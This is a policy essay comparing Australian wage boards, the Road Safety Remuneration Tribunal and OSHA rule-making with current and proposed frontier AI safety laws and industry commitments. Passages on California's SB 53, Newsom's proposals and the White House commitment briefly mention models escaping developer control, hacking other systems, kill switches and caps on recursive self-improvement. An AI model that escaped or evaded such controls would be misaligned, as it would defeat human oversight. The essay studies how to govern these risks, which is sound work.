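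Parliament did delegate some of the harder questions. A public health board could set how much air space and ventilation each worker needed. If an inspector or expert reported that machinery, escaping steam or electricity was likely to hurt somebody, the minister could order the factory to take whatever steps he thought necessary, and give the same order to any other factory with the same danger. That power was about as vague as "fair and reasonable", but parliament gave it to a minister acting on expert reports, not to a panel of employers and workers.

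The Act doesn't explain the difference, but we can guess some of the reasons. The government already employed people who understood dangerous factories. Victoria had set up a permanent inspectorate in 1885, and eMelbourne credits the inspectors with leading efforts to identify problems and draft later reforms. Knowledge about pay was mostly held by people in the trades. A rule about walls, like the limit on hours, could also apply to every factory, but a single wage could not. Bargaining also suits wages better than safety. If employers offer 6s and workers want 7s, 6s 6d may be a sensible answer, but splitting the difference is a bad way to decide how much pressure a boiler can take.

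The people who invented wages boards did not think of them as a way to make factories safe, which counts against borrowing them for AI. But more than a century later, Australia asked a tribunal to save lives, mainly by setting pay.

### The Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal

Crashes involving heavy vehicles were killing around 200 people a year on Australian roads. Some truck drivers were employees, and an award set a legal minimum for their pay. Others were owner-drivers, who ran their own trucks as independent contractors and usually had no legal minimum.

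In *Compromising Road Transport Supply Chain Regulation* (2017), Rawling, Johnstone and Nossar trace the danger in road transport to the companies that order the freight. Coles and Woolworths, which together sold about 70 per cent of Australia's groceries, could dictate prices and delivery times to transport companies. The transport companies subcontracted some of the work to smaller fleets at lower rates, and the smaller fleets might hire owner-drivers for even less. An owner-driver who earned nothing for hours spent queuing and loading could make up the money by speeding, skipping rest or putting off repairs.

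A parliamentary committee had heard much the same in 2000, including from a driver who had "never ever worked harder to try and make nothing". According to *Bills Digest no. 109, 2015–16* (Pyburne 2016), a briefing for members of parliament, the committee concluded that governments could do little about freight rates. Michael Quinlan and Lance Wright disagreed in a 2008 report for the National Transport Commission and recommended compulsory "safe rates". To set these rates, a Labor government created the Tribunal, which started work in July 2012.

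The Tribunal could set minimum pay for employees and owner-drivers, and require payment for loading and waiting. It could also impose duties on anyone in the supply chain, including a supermarket that had never dealt with the driver. It had to publish a draft of each order and consult on it. Each order had to be made by a bench of three or five people, consisting of the president, members of the Fair Work Commission and industry members. The industry members had to know a field such as transport, business or workplace safety, but unlike the members of a wages board, they did not have to represent employers and workers in equal numbers.

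### Does better pay prevent crashes?

During the political fight over the Tribunal, Quinlan reviewed the evidence in *Do better pay rates for truck drivers improve safety?* (2016), citing Australian research in which drivers on trip rates drove 15 km an hour faster on average than drivers on fixed rates such as hourly wages. A 2007 study found that payment by results was among the strongest predictors of drug use by long-distance drivers. Michael Belzer, an American economist who reviewed the article, added figures from his own research. At one large US trucking company, 10 per cent more pay per mile was associated with a 40 per cent lower probability of a crash. Across 102 companies, 10 per cent more pay was associated with a crash rate only 9.2 per cent lower.

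Both men were defending their own work, and most of the studies compared different drivers at a single point in time. Rex Deighton-Smith, a consultant whom the new conservative government appointed to review the Tribunal in 2013, was much less impressed by the evidence. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Road Safety Remuneration System in Australia*, he found that three widely cited studies of drivers' pay and crashes reached three different conclusions. Belzer's study found a strong effect. A later analysis of the same data found that higher pay reduced crashes up to a point and then increased them, but didn't explain why. The third study found a weak effect.

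Deighton-Smith also suggested that companies that pay more may have fewer crashes because they attract better drivers. If so, a legal minimum would reduce crashes by less than the studies suggest, since companies can't all hire the same good drivers.

Deighton-Smith then disputed the claim that trucking was in crisis. Quinlan and Wright had reported no significant change in deaths from crashes involving articulated trucks between the early 1990s and 2007. The totals for 1992 and 2007 were almost identical, at 181 and 182. But Deighton-Smith's trend line shows deaths falling by about five a year, with 1992 unusually far below the trend and 2007 above it. His line starts in 1986, several years before the period Quinlan and Wright described. His stronger point is that trucks were travelling much further. Over 24 years, deaths per kilometre fell by 76 per cent for articulated trucks and 70 per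 cent for all vehicles.

New South Wales had regulated owner-drivers' pay for decades, and Deighton-Smith found no sign that its trucks were safer than those in Australia as a whole. That comparison could easily miss a modest benefit, because the national figures include New South Wales. He also looked only at crashes, leaving out speeding and drug use, where the evidence for the Tribunal was strongest. BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes more recent research on over 40,000 American trucking companies, which finds that the link between pay and crashes depends on the state of the labour market.

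Trip rates probably encourage dangerous driving. The Tribunal had to choose a minimum rate even though it is much less certain how many lives that would save.

### The payments order

The Tribunal began cautiously. Its first order, which applied from May 2014, required safe driving plans, training, and drug and alcohol policies. The Conversation's *Controversial history of Road Safety Tribunal shows minimum pay was doomed* notes that the order's only specific rule about pay was that owner-drivers' invoices had to be paid within 30 days. Rawling and colleagues suspect that the Tribunal lacked confidence because the conservative Coalition, which wanted to abolish it, had won the 2013 election.

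Setting minimum rates took longer. The Tribunal held conferences with the parties in 2014, and in April 2015 it published a model of truck running costs by the accounting firm KPMG. A draft order in August used KPMG's rates. Industry groups objected that the rates were above market, but when the Tribunal asked for the data behind such claims, nobody supplied it by the original deadline. Hugh McKay's barrister had also had little evidence in the Harvester case in 1907. The Tribunal nevertheless cut some of the rates before making the final order on 18 December 2015, which was to start on 4 April 2016.

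It covered owner-drivers who carried goods for supermarket chains or drove long distances (interstate trips of more than 200 km or return trips of more than 500 km). They would receive minimum rates per hour and per kilometre, including pay for waiting, loading, cleaning and refuelling. The rates would rise by 2 per cent every April. The two companies above the hirer in the supply chain had to check each year that the hirer was paying properly.

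Some of the drafting was poor. A supermarket could probably escape the duty to audit by putting another company between itself and the transport firm. A family that hired an owner-driver to move its furniture interstate could become responsible for paying the legal rate.

The more serious problem was that the order set rates only for owner-drivers. Employees already had minimum pay under awards, but an owner-driver who had won work by charging less could no longer do so, and customers might give the work to a large fleet instead. Many owner-drivers had borrowed heavily to buy their trucks, so losing a few customers could ruin them. Victoria's large brewers had backed a minimum wage to gain this kind of advantage over cheaper rivals, but here the cheaper rivals were the people the Tribunal was trying to protect. Large companies don't seem to have captured the Tribunal, since the transport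 firms Toll and Linfox had opposed the proposed rates.

As April approached, truckers and their associations asked for more time. Even the Transport Workers' Union, along with Linfox and Toll, recommended waiting until October and phasing in the rates over a year, as Fully Loaded, a trucking news site, reported. On 1 April the Tribunal refused. A Federal Court judge suspended the order the same day, but the union appealed and three weeks of confusion followed:

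- On 7 April the full Federal Court lifted the suspension, and the rates became law at 4.15 that afternoon.
- The Fair Work Ombudsman, which was supposed to enforce them, said it would not pursue early breaches because so many people were confused.
- On 18 April the government introduced a bill to abolish the Tribunal.
- At midnight, as 21 April began, the Tribunal and both its orders ceased to exist, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Road Safety Remuneration System*.

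The minimum rates had taken nearly three and a half years to make and lasted less than two weeks.

Rawling and colleagues argue that the Tribunal should have had a chance to amend the order. It could certainly have corrected the mistake about removalists without parliament, and easy correction is supposed to be a main advantage of tribunals. But it had just refused a delay that the union itself recommended. Rawling had also given evidence to the Tribunal about the draft order, so he was not a neutral observer.

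A later inquiry by the federal small business ombudsman found that the order had made owner-drivers uncompetitive and was too complex to introduce so quickly. Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, lists the findings on its website, including reports to the inquiry that some owner-drivers had taken their own lives under the added hardship.

### Two reviews and their numbers

The government released two reviews of the Tribunal on 1 April 2016, three days before the rates were due to start. Deighton-Smith finished the earlier one in April 2014. He received 26 written submissions and consulted nine organisations directly, according to a summary of Deighton-Smith (2014), in *Review of the Road Safety Remuneration System 2014*. Pyburne quotes his admission that he could not quantify the Tribunal's future burdens "in any meaningful sense", but he still concluded that they were substantial.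 He could hardly have measured the Tribunal's effect on safety either, because neither order applied yet.

The consulting firm PwC had more evidence for its *Review of the Road Safety Remuneration System 2016* (2016), which drew on 17 consultations and 206 survey responses. But PwC finished in January 2016, before anyone had paid the new rates, so its review was also a forecast. According to Fully Loaded's *Review sees benefit in RSRT removal*, PwC found that the two orders would cost the economy more than $2 billion over 15 years, and that the costs would exceed the benefits in every case it considered. The net cost was eight times what PwC had estimated in 2011, when it told the previous government that there were valid economic grounds for a tribunal.

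PwC expected the Tribunal's orders to reduce crashes by 10 and 18 per cent, according to The Conversation's *Full response from a spokeswoman for Brendan O'Connor*, in which the Labor opposition quoted the parts of PwC's review that supported its case. PwC therefore disagreed with the other reviewer, Deighton-Smith, who doubted that higher pay would make the roads much safer. But PwC thought the improvement cost too much.

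The Office of Best Practice Regulation's *Abolition of the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal* gives the government's own estimate, that abolition would save $444.5 million a year in regulatory costs. This is more than three times the yearly average of PwC's $2 billion, so the two figures can't measure the same things. All these numbers are guesses about rates that were in force for 13 days.

### The power returns

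For more than eight years after 2016, no federal tribunal could set minimum pay for owner-drivers. The government promised any savings to the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, which enforced safety rules but had no power over pay.

Anthony Albanese defended safe rates in 2016 as Labor's transport spokesman. In 2024, with Albanese as prime minister, parliament gave the Fair Work Commission a similar power. Since August of that year, the commission has been able to set minimum standards for road transport contractors and for people who find work through digital platforms, such as food delivery riders. It can also bind companies further up a transport chain, or issue non-binding guidelines.

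The new law seems designed to avoid another 2016. Before making an order for road transport, the Commission must consult an industry advisory group and be satisfied that the order won't unduly harm the viability and competitiveness of owner-drivers. These conditions make a sudden shock less likely, but they also give opponents more grounds to object. *Road Transport Regulation* (Belzer and Peetz 2025), a paper on the Transport Workers' Union's website, supports this kind of regulation for workers who are not employees and argues that drivers need explicit pay for non-driving work.

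In November 2025 the food delivery platforms Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed with the union on minimum pay of $31.30 an hour from July 2026, and asked the Commission to approve the agreement. Richard O'Connor relied on the same kind of agreement for farm machinery workers in 1907.

### How long does an ordinary safety agency take?

Three and a half years was quick compared with the pace of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes national workplace safety rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's auditors, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. These took an average of seven years and nine months. A rule on construction scaffolds took 19 years.

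OSHA has to prove much more than a wages board did. It must show that employers in each affected industry have the technology to comply and can afford to. To find out, its staff visit workplaces, but usually only where the employer lets them in. A survey of an industry takes at least a year to design and get approved. OSHA must also assess costs and benefits, consult small businesses about many rules, and hold public hearings at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses. Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court.

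People can die because of these delays. OSHA took almost 13 years to require devices that stop heavy machinery from being switched on while somebody is cleaning or repairing it. It later credited the rule with a 55 per cent fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies.

Rules made quickly may not survive in court. The quickest of the 58 standards, which updated OSHA's limits on exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months, and a court threw out all of it. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but GAO found that it had not done so since 1983 because the required evidence was so hard to assemble. OSHA tried again in November 2021, during the covid pandemic, when it told large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule two months later.

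Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. The nine standards for which Congress or the courts set a timetable took about 55 months, compared with roughly 100 for the others. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of rules that had deadlines, and Congress excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

OSHA's record since the 2012 GAO report is not obviously better. Its rule on silica dust took about 19 years, from 1997 to 2016, and its rule on slippery floors and other walking surfaces took about 13, from 2003 to 2016.

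OSHA is also slow to revise old rules. In its first two years it adopted many standards that industry bodies had already written, and most had not changed four decades later, though machinery had changed greatly. The law does not require OSHA to review them. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that a legal duty to review certain air pollution standards regularly had helped them keep the work going. Victoria's parliament used a blunter method in 1896, when it made the whole Factories and Shops Act expire soon after 1900 unless a later parliament renewed it.

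The comparison slightly favors the Australian Tribunal, because its payments order covered two parts of one industry, while an OSHA standard may cover thousands of different workplaces. But the Tribunal also had more freedom than OSHA, since it could choose any rate it considered appropriate after consulting. That freedom saved years of work, but it left the Tribunal with little proof to offer when truckers said the rates would ruin them.

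### AI in the workplace

Australian tribunals have had some control over new technology at work since 1984, when the federal commission ruled that employers should consult workers about major changes. Awards now require an employer that has decided on a major change, including one in technology, to tell the affected employees and discuss with them how to reduce the harm. The rule covers AI, though it doesn't mention it by name, but it doesn't let workers or the Fair Work Commission veto the technology.

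Consultation can still embarrass an employer into changing its mind. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to the Commission. The bank then reversed the cuts and apologised.

New South Wales has gone further by adding rules to its workplace safety law on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the system doesn't endanger workers' health and safety. It must also consider whether the system creates unreasonable workloads, targets or surveillance, or discriminates between workers. Union officials who hold entry permits can inspect a system if they suspect a breach, so they can check an employer's claims about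 software that its own managers may not fully understand.

The New South Wales parliament has put the safety duty in a statute and relied on inspection to enforce it, as Victoria's did in 1896. A Victorian inspector could check compliance by counting the seats in a shop, but the New South Wales law gives no figure for a reasonable workload.

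## Who sets safety requirements for frontier AI now, and who revises them?

California's law, like that of New South Wales, requires safety without giving a figure for it, but California lets the companies set their own standards. California's choice matters because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). New York and Illinois have followed its example, while the European Union has given officials a larger role in setting standards. Since July 2026, politicians and AI companies have proposed at least six other schemes.

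We can compare each of these with a wages board by asking who writes the requirement, who may change it and how often, and who has a seat.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, puts most of its duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, or intend to. Each company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the company manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It might do this by helping somebody make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

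The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights, the numbers needed to run a stolen copy of the model. But the company only has to describe its approach to each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could apparently comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

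California requires the developers it covers to publish their own safety promises and keep them, much as if Victoria had told each bootmaker to write its own wage list, post it by the factory door and pay those wages. Publication has some value, since outsiders can see what was promised, whereas Hugh McKay's wages book was private until he applied for his tax exemption. California's attorney general can also sue a developer that breaks its published promises. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered.

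Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The Act does not stop them from lowering their standards. The Boot Board also cut its minimum wage, in 1897, but half its members represented workers and could vote against the cut.

Legislators kept control of the Act's definitions, which determine who has to comply. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final version requires a vote of the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to redefine "frontier model" and two related terms. It must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government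 bodies, and whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The first report could address whether the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still identifies the right models.

California's Department will hold an annual review, as the Fair Work Commission does. The Commission uses its review to set a new minimum wage, but the Department will only advise on which companies the law should cover, not on what they must do.

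State officials can change one small part of the system themselves, which is incident reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Office can instead accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict, but must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule becomes too weak.

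SB 53 provides for one body with reserved seats. Its 14 members would be three from unions, three from groups such as consumer advocates, and eight academics and technical experts. Their job would be to plan a public computing centre, not to set safety rules, and they would start only if the legislature provided the money. The body would dissolve once it had delivered its plan.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers set their own safety requirements first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and publish the evidence. Government can then check that evidence and use it to write better rules.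 The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The wages boards relied on inside knowledge too, but workers could challenge what employers said. Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework alone.

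### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

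New York also has a dedicated office, a new branch of the state's financial regulator, which is registering developers and will oversee incident reports (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general, Letitia James, set up a separate enforcement team on 17 November.

New York's AI oversight office may grow into something like a standing body. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That requirement would apply to the model itself and go well beyond paperwork. To act as a standing body, the office would need to be able to impose such a requirement without a new vote in the legislature, which it hasn't had a chance to try. It also needs more staff, having made its first full-time hire only in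 September 2026.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which starts in 2027.

### The European Union's Act and code

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are about as general as "fair and reasonable", and the Act leaves the detail to a code of practice.

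The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), organised the drafting of the code and published it in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on drafts but had no vote.

Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties, and those that refuse must show this some other way. In 2025 Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Richard O'Connor's 1907 wage scale for tax exemptions worked in much the same way, but employers and workers had agreed on it, whereas the code's chairs could overrule everyone they had consulted.

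The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The AI Office is supposed to encourage revision of the code "as appropriate", but the Act sets no timetable. Changing the duties would take a new EU law.

The Commission can impose stronger penalties than the American states can. Since August 2026 the Act has allowed it to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

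### Two British committees

Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only when developers cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's protections.

Several gaps are in the government's powers. It can't require developers to let it see a model before release or to report incidents, and it can't stop them from deploying a dangerous model. No one has to independently check a company's safety claims, and a company can release a model without first producing evidence that it is safe. The committee also wants tighter controls on models that companies train and use internally, and stronger safeguards before companies release model weights, because they can't take them back afterwards. There are also gaps in compensation for people who are harmed and in protection for whistleblowers.

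The remaining gap, which the committee puts first, is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The committee seems to share Higgins's view that elected politicians should settle such questions, since it argues that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

The committee also says that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with technology, which is hard to achieve if ministers and parliament make more of the decisions. One of its five suggested approaches is a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. A duty that broad wouldn't specify how much testing is enough, so judges would have to decide if ministers didn't. Enforcement would also be difficult because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models.

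In September a different committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had gone further towards a tribunal. It called for a single independent body, created by statute, with power to set codes of practice and punish companies (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Such a body could revise its codes without waiting for parliament. But neither committee can make law, and the government may ignore both.

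### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would also leave the details to an official. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes its main provisions, using a summary from the bill's sponsors.

Under the bill, large developers would publish frameworks, much as they do in California, but an under secretary in the Department of Commerce would decide the minimum each framework must contain. The under secretary could also change the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to assess them continuously.

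This would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that each company can choose its own minimum. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider any comments they receive, so academics and campaigners could comment on a rule but not vote on it. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, follows much the same procedure and is very slow, though the under secretary might not have to prove as much to justify a rule.

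The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It has had little support from the president or House leadership. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed federal legislation in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI.

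### Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out another plan for legislation in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The plan would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Government could block training runs that looked too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

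If Congress wrote a 60-day wait into a statute, only Congress could change it. But the right length depends on how long it takes to test a new model properly and how much the model speeds up research, and both could change within a year. Parliaments used to leave this kind of number to wages boards.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he suggested for the law. Anthropic introduced the wait quickly because it needed nobody's permission, but it can shorten or drop the wait for the same reason.

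### California reconsiders

In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California's government proposed to go well beyond it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards. Developers would need independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors.

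Four outside experts advised on the plan. Three are professors, and the fourth is a former White House official who once led product work at Google and Twitter. None of them represents a developer or a union.

These are still only recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January. If he does, California will have rethought its approach faster than the Arbitration Court ever rethought the 1907 wage. A statute can change quickly when frightening events occur under a willing governor, but nobody can plan when that will happen.

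California may have come close to creating a permanent body to set AI standards. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gave the bill's official subject as a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission". Newsom signed SB 813 in September, but his executive order and his November announcement mention no commission. They describe only a scheme for certifying private organisations to check AI systems, and those organisations still need a standard to check against.

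Another bill followed in December. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for recursive self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

The Arbitration Court had a price index to guide its quarterly adjustments. There is no agreed index of how dangerous self-improving AI is, so the Office would have to rely heavily on judgment. Making four such decisions a year would be a lot of work for an agency that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

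### What the companies have promised

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes as a four-point plan. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to have an independent board committee review progress reports on their controls.

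The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was only a start, but Duball's account includes no date for revising it. Only the president and the chief executives took part, which left out everybody who might want a stricter promise.

Even so, a future regulator could cite the commitment to show that outside evaluation is practical, much as Higgins relied on what respectable employers already paid. That would work only if the companies keep the commitment.

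Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a more permanent arrangement, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

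The companies' model for the Authority is FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers run to regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most changes to its rules and can punish it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The companies wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the Authority would be more like an employers' association that publishes a wage scale, and a developer that disliked a rule could presumably leave.

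### Is any of these a tribunal?

No arrangement now in force is fully a tribunal in the sense used here. The European Commission comes closest. It is permanent, its AI Office consulted widely on the code, and it can change the threshold and punish developers. But companies can decline to sign the code, which contains most of the detail.

Two of the proposed regulators would probably meet the definition, if written comments count as a hearing. The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would consult the public and then set binding rules for developers, and the independent body that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants could do much the same. Both would resemble an ordinary safety agency more than a wages board, where employers and workers voted on the rule themselves. None of the schemes, as described so far, gives a vote to the people a dangerous model might harm.

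| Arrangement | Who writes the requirement | Who may change it | How often | Who has a seat | Tribunal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages board | The board | The board | Whenever it met | Employers and workers equally, plus a chair | Yes |
| Arbitration Court | The judges | The judges | When a party applied; every quarter from 1922 to 1953 | Unions and employers argued, judges decided | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Each developer | The developer; legislators for definitions | Yearly review | The developer; others advise on definitions | No |
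| RAISE Act (New York) | Each developer, within the Act | The developer; legislators; perhaps the new office | Not yet in force | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act and code | EU legislators; expert chairs for the code | The Commission for the threshold; the AI Office organises changes to the code | No fixed timetable | Many consulted, without a vote | Nearly |
| Commons committee's proposals | Government and parliament | Government and parliament | No fixed timetable | Ministers and MPs, with expert advice | No |
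| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An under secretary sets the minimum | The under secretary | By new regulation | Anyone may comment | Probably, if passed |
| Amodei's plan | Congress | Congress, unless it delegates the power | By new law | Legislators; outside evaluators do the checking | No |
| Joint Commitment | The White House and six companies | The same parties | No date announced | The president and chief executives | No |
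| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority | The Authority | Not announced | Three developers so far | No, unless it can bind developers |

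## Could a tribunal decide how safe an AI system must be?

Higgins had to turn "fair and reasonable" into a wage that manufacturers could pay. A tribunal for AI would probably start with a similar phrase, such as "acceptably safe", and have to turn it into requirements that developers could meet.

"Seven shillings a day" is a precise rule, while "fair and reasonable" is an open standard. As Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of law, a rule usually takes more work to create, because somebody has to settle the details in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone has to work out what it means before acting, and a judge has to do so again afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

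A detailed rule is worth writing if people will apply it often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $6 million to write and $100,000 each time somebody applies it, while a vague duty costs $1 million to write and $600,000 each time. After ten cases both have cost $7 million, and from then on the rule is cheaper. If the rule goes out of date after five cases, the vague duty is cheaper.

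A safety rule for frontier AI would apply to few companies. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A rule for so few companies might not last long enough to justify the work of writing it, which favours an open standard. But courts usually apply open standards after somebody has been hurt, which would be far too late to prevent an epidemic.

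Higgins's method offers a way around this. He judged one factory under the open standard, then published a schedule that other manufacturers could use as a rule. An AI tribunal could do the same with one model before its release. To copy him fully, it would need a vague duty, an applicant who must prove compliance, a benefit withheld until the applicant does so, and a result that similar companies can rely on. A legislature could easily enact the vague duty, but the other three conditions would be harder to meet.

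### The safety case as proof

A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is the nearest thing to the proof that Higgins demanded from Hugh McKay. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer would write the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent reviewer would check it, and a board or regulator would decide.

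A safety case splits a large claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. A developer who claims that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that its filters stop users from getting it, and each argument needs different tests.

Anthropic published something close to a safety case in February 2026, arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion.

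METR's finding was about the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. In a tribunal, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. A tribunal that agreed with METR would have to refuse approval if Anthropic had to prove that the model was safe, but on the same evidence it would approve the model if objectors had to prove that it was dangerous. McKay lost largely because the burden was on him.

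The burden of proof can also shift without anyone deciding to move it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen earlier flights damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove it was safe. A statute that put the burden on the developer would make this drift harder, though a tribunal that had approved twenty models without trouble might still require less evidence for the twenty-first.

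Safety engineers also criticise how AI companies use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases rely on tests of a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful choices throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision the company has already made. A tribunal could reduce this problem by asking for records of how the developer trained the model and which dangers it considered along the way.

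A deeper doubt is whether the method suits AI at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and frontier AI probably has more of those than a nuclear reactor.

### Giving developers a reason to apply

McKay applied to Higgins because approval would save him £6 in tax on every harvester. In 2025 a Californian senator, Jerry McNerney, proposed rewarding AI developers with protection from lawsuits instead. His bill, SB 813, would have had the state attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

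The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. Lawyers for consumers said that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety practices, so a developer with a strong certificate didn't need immunity.

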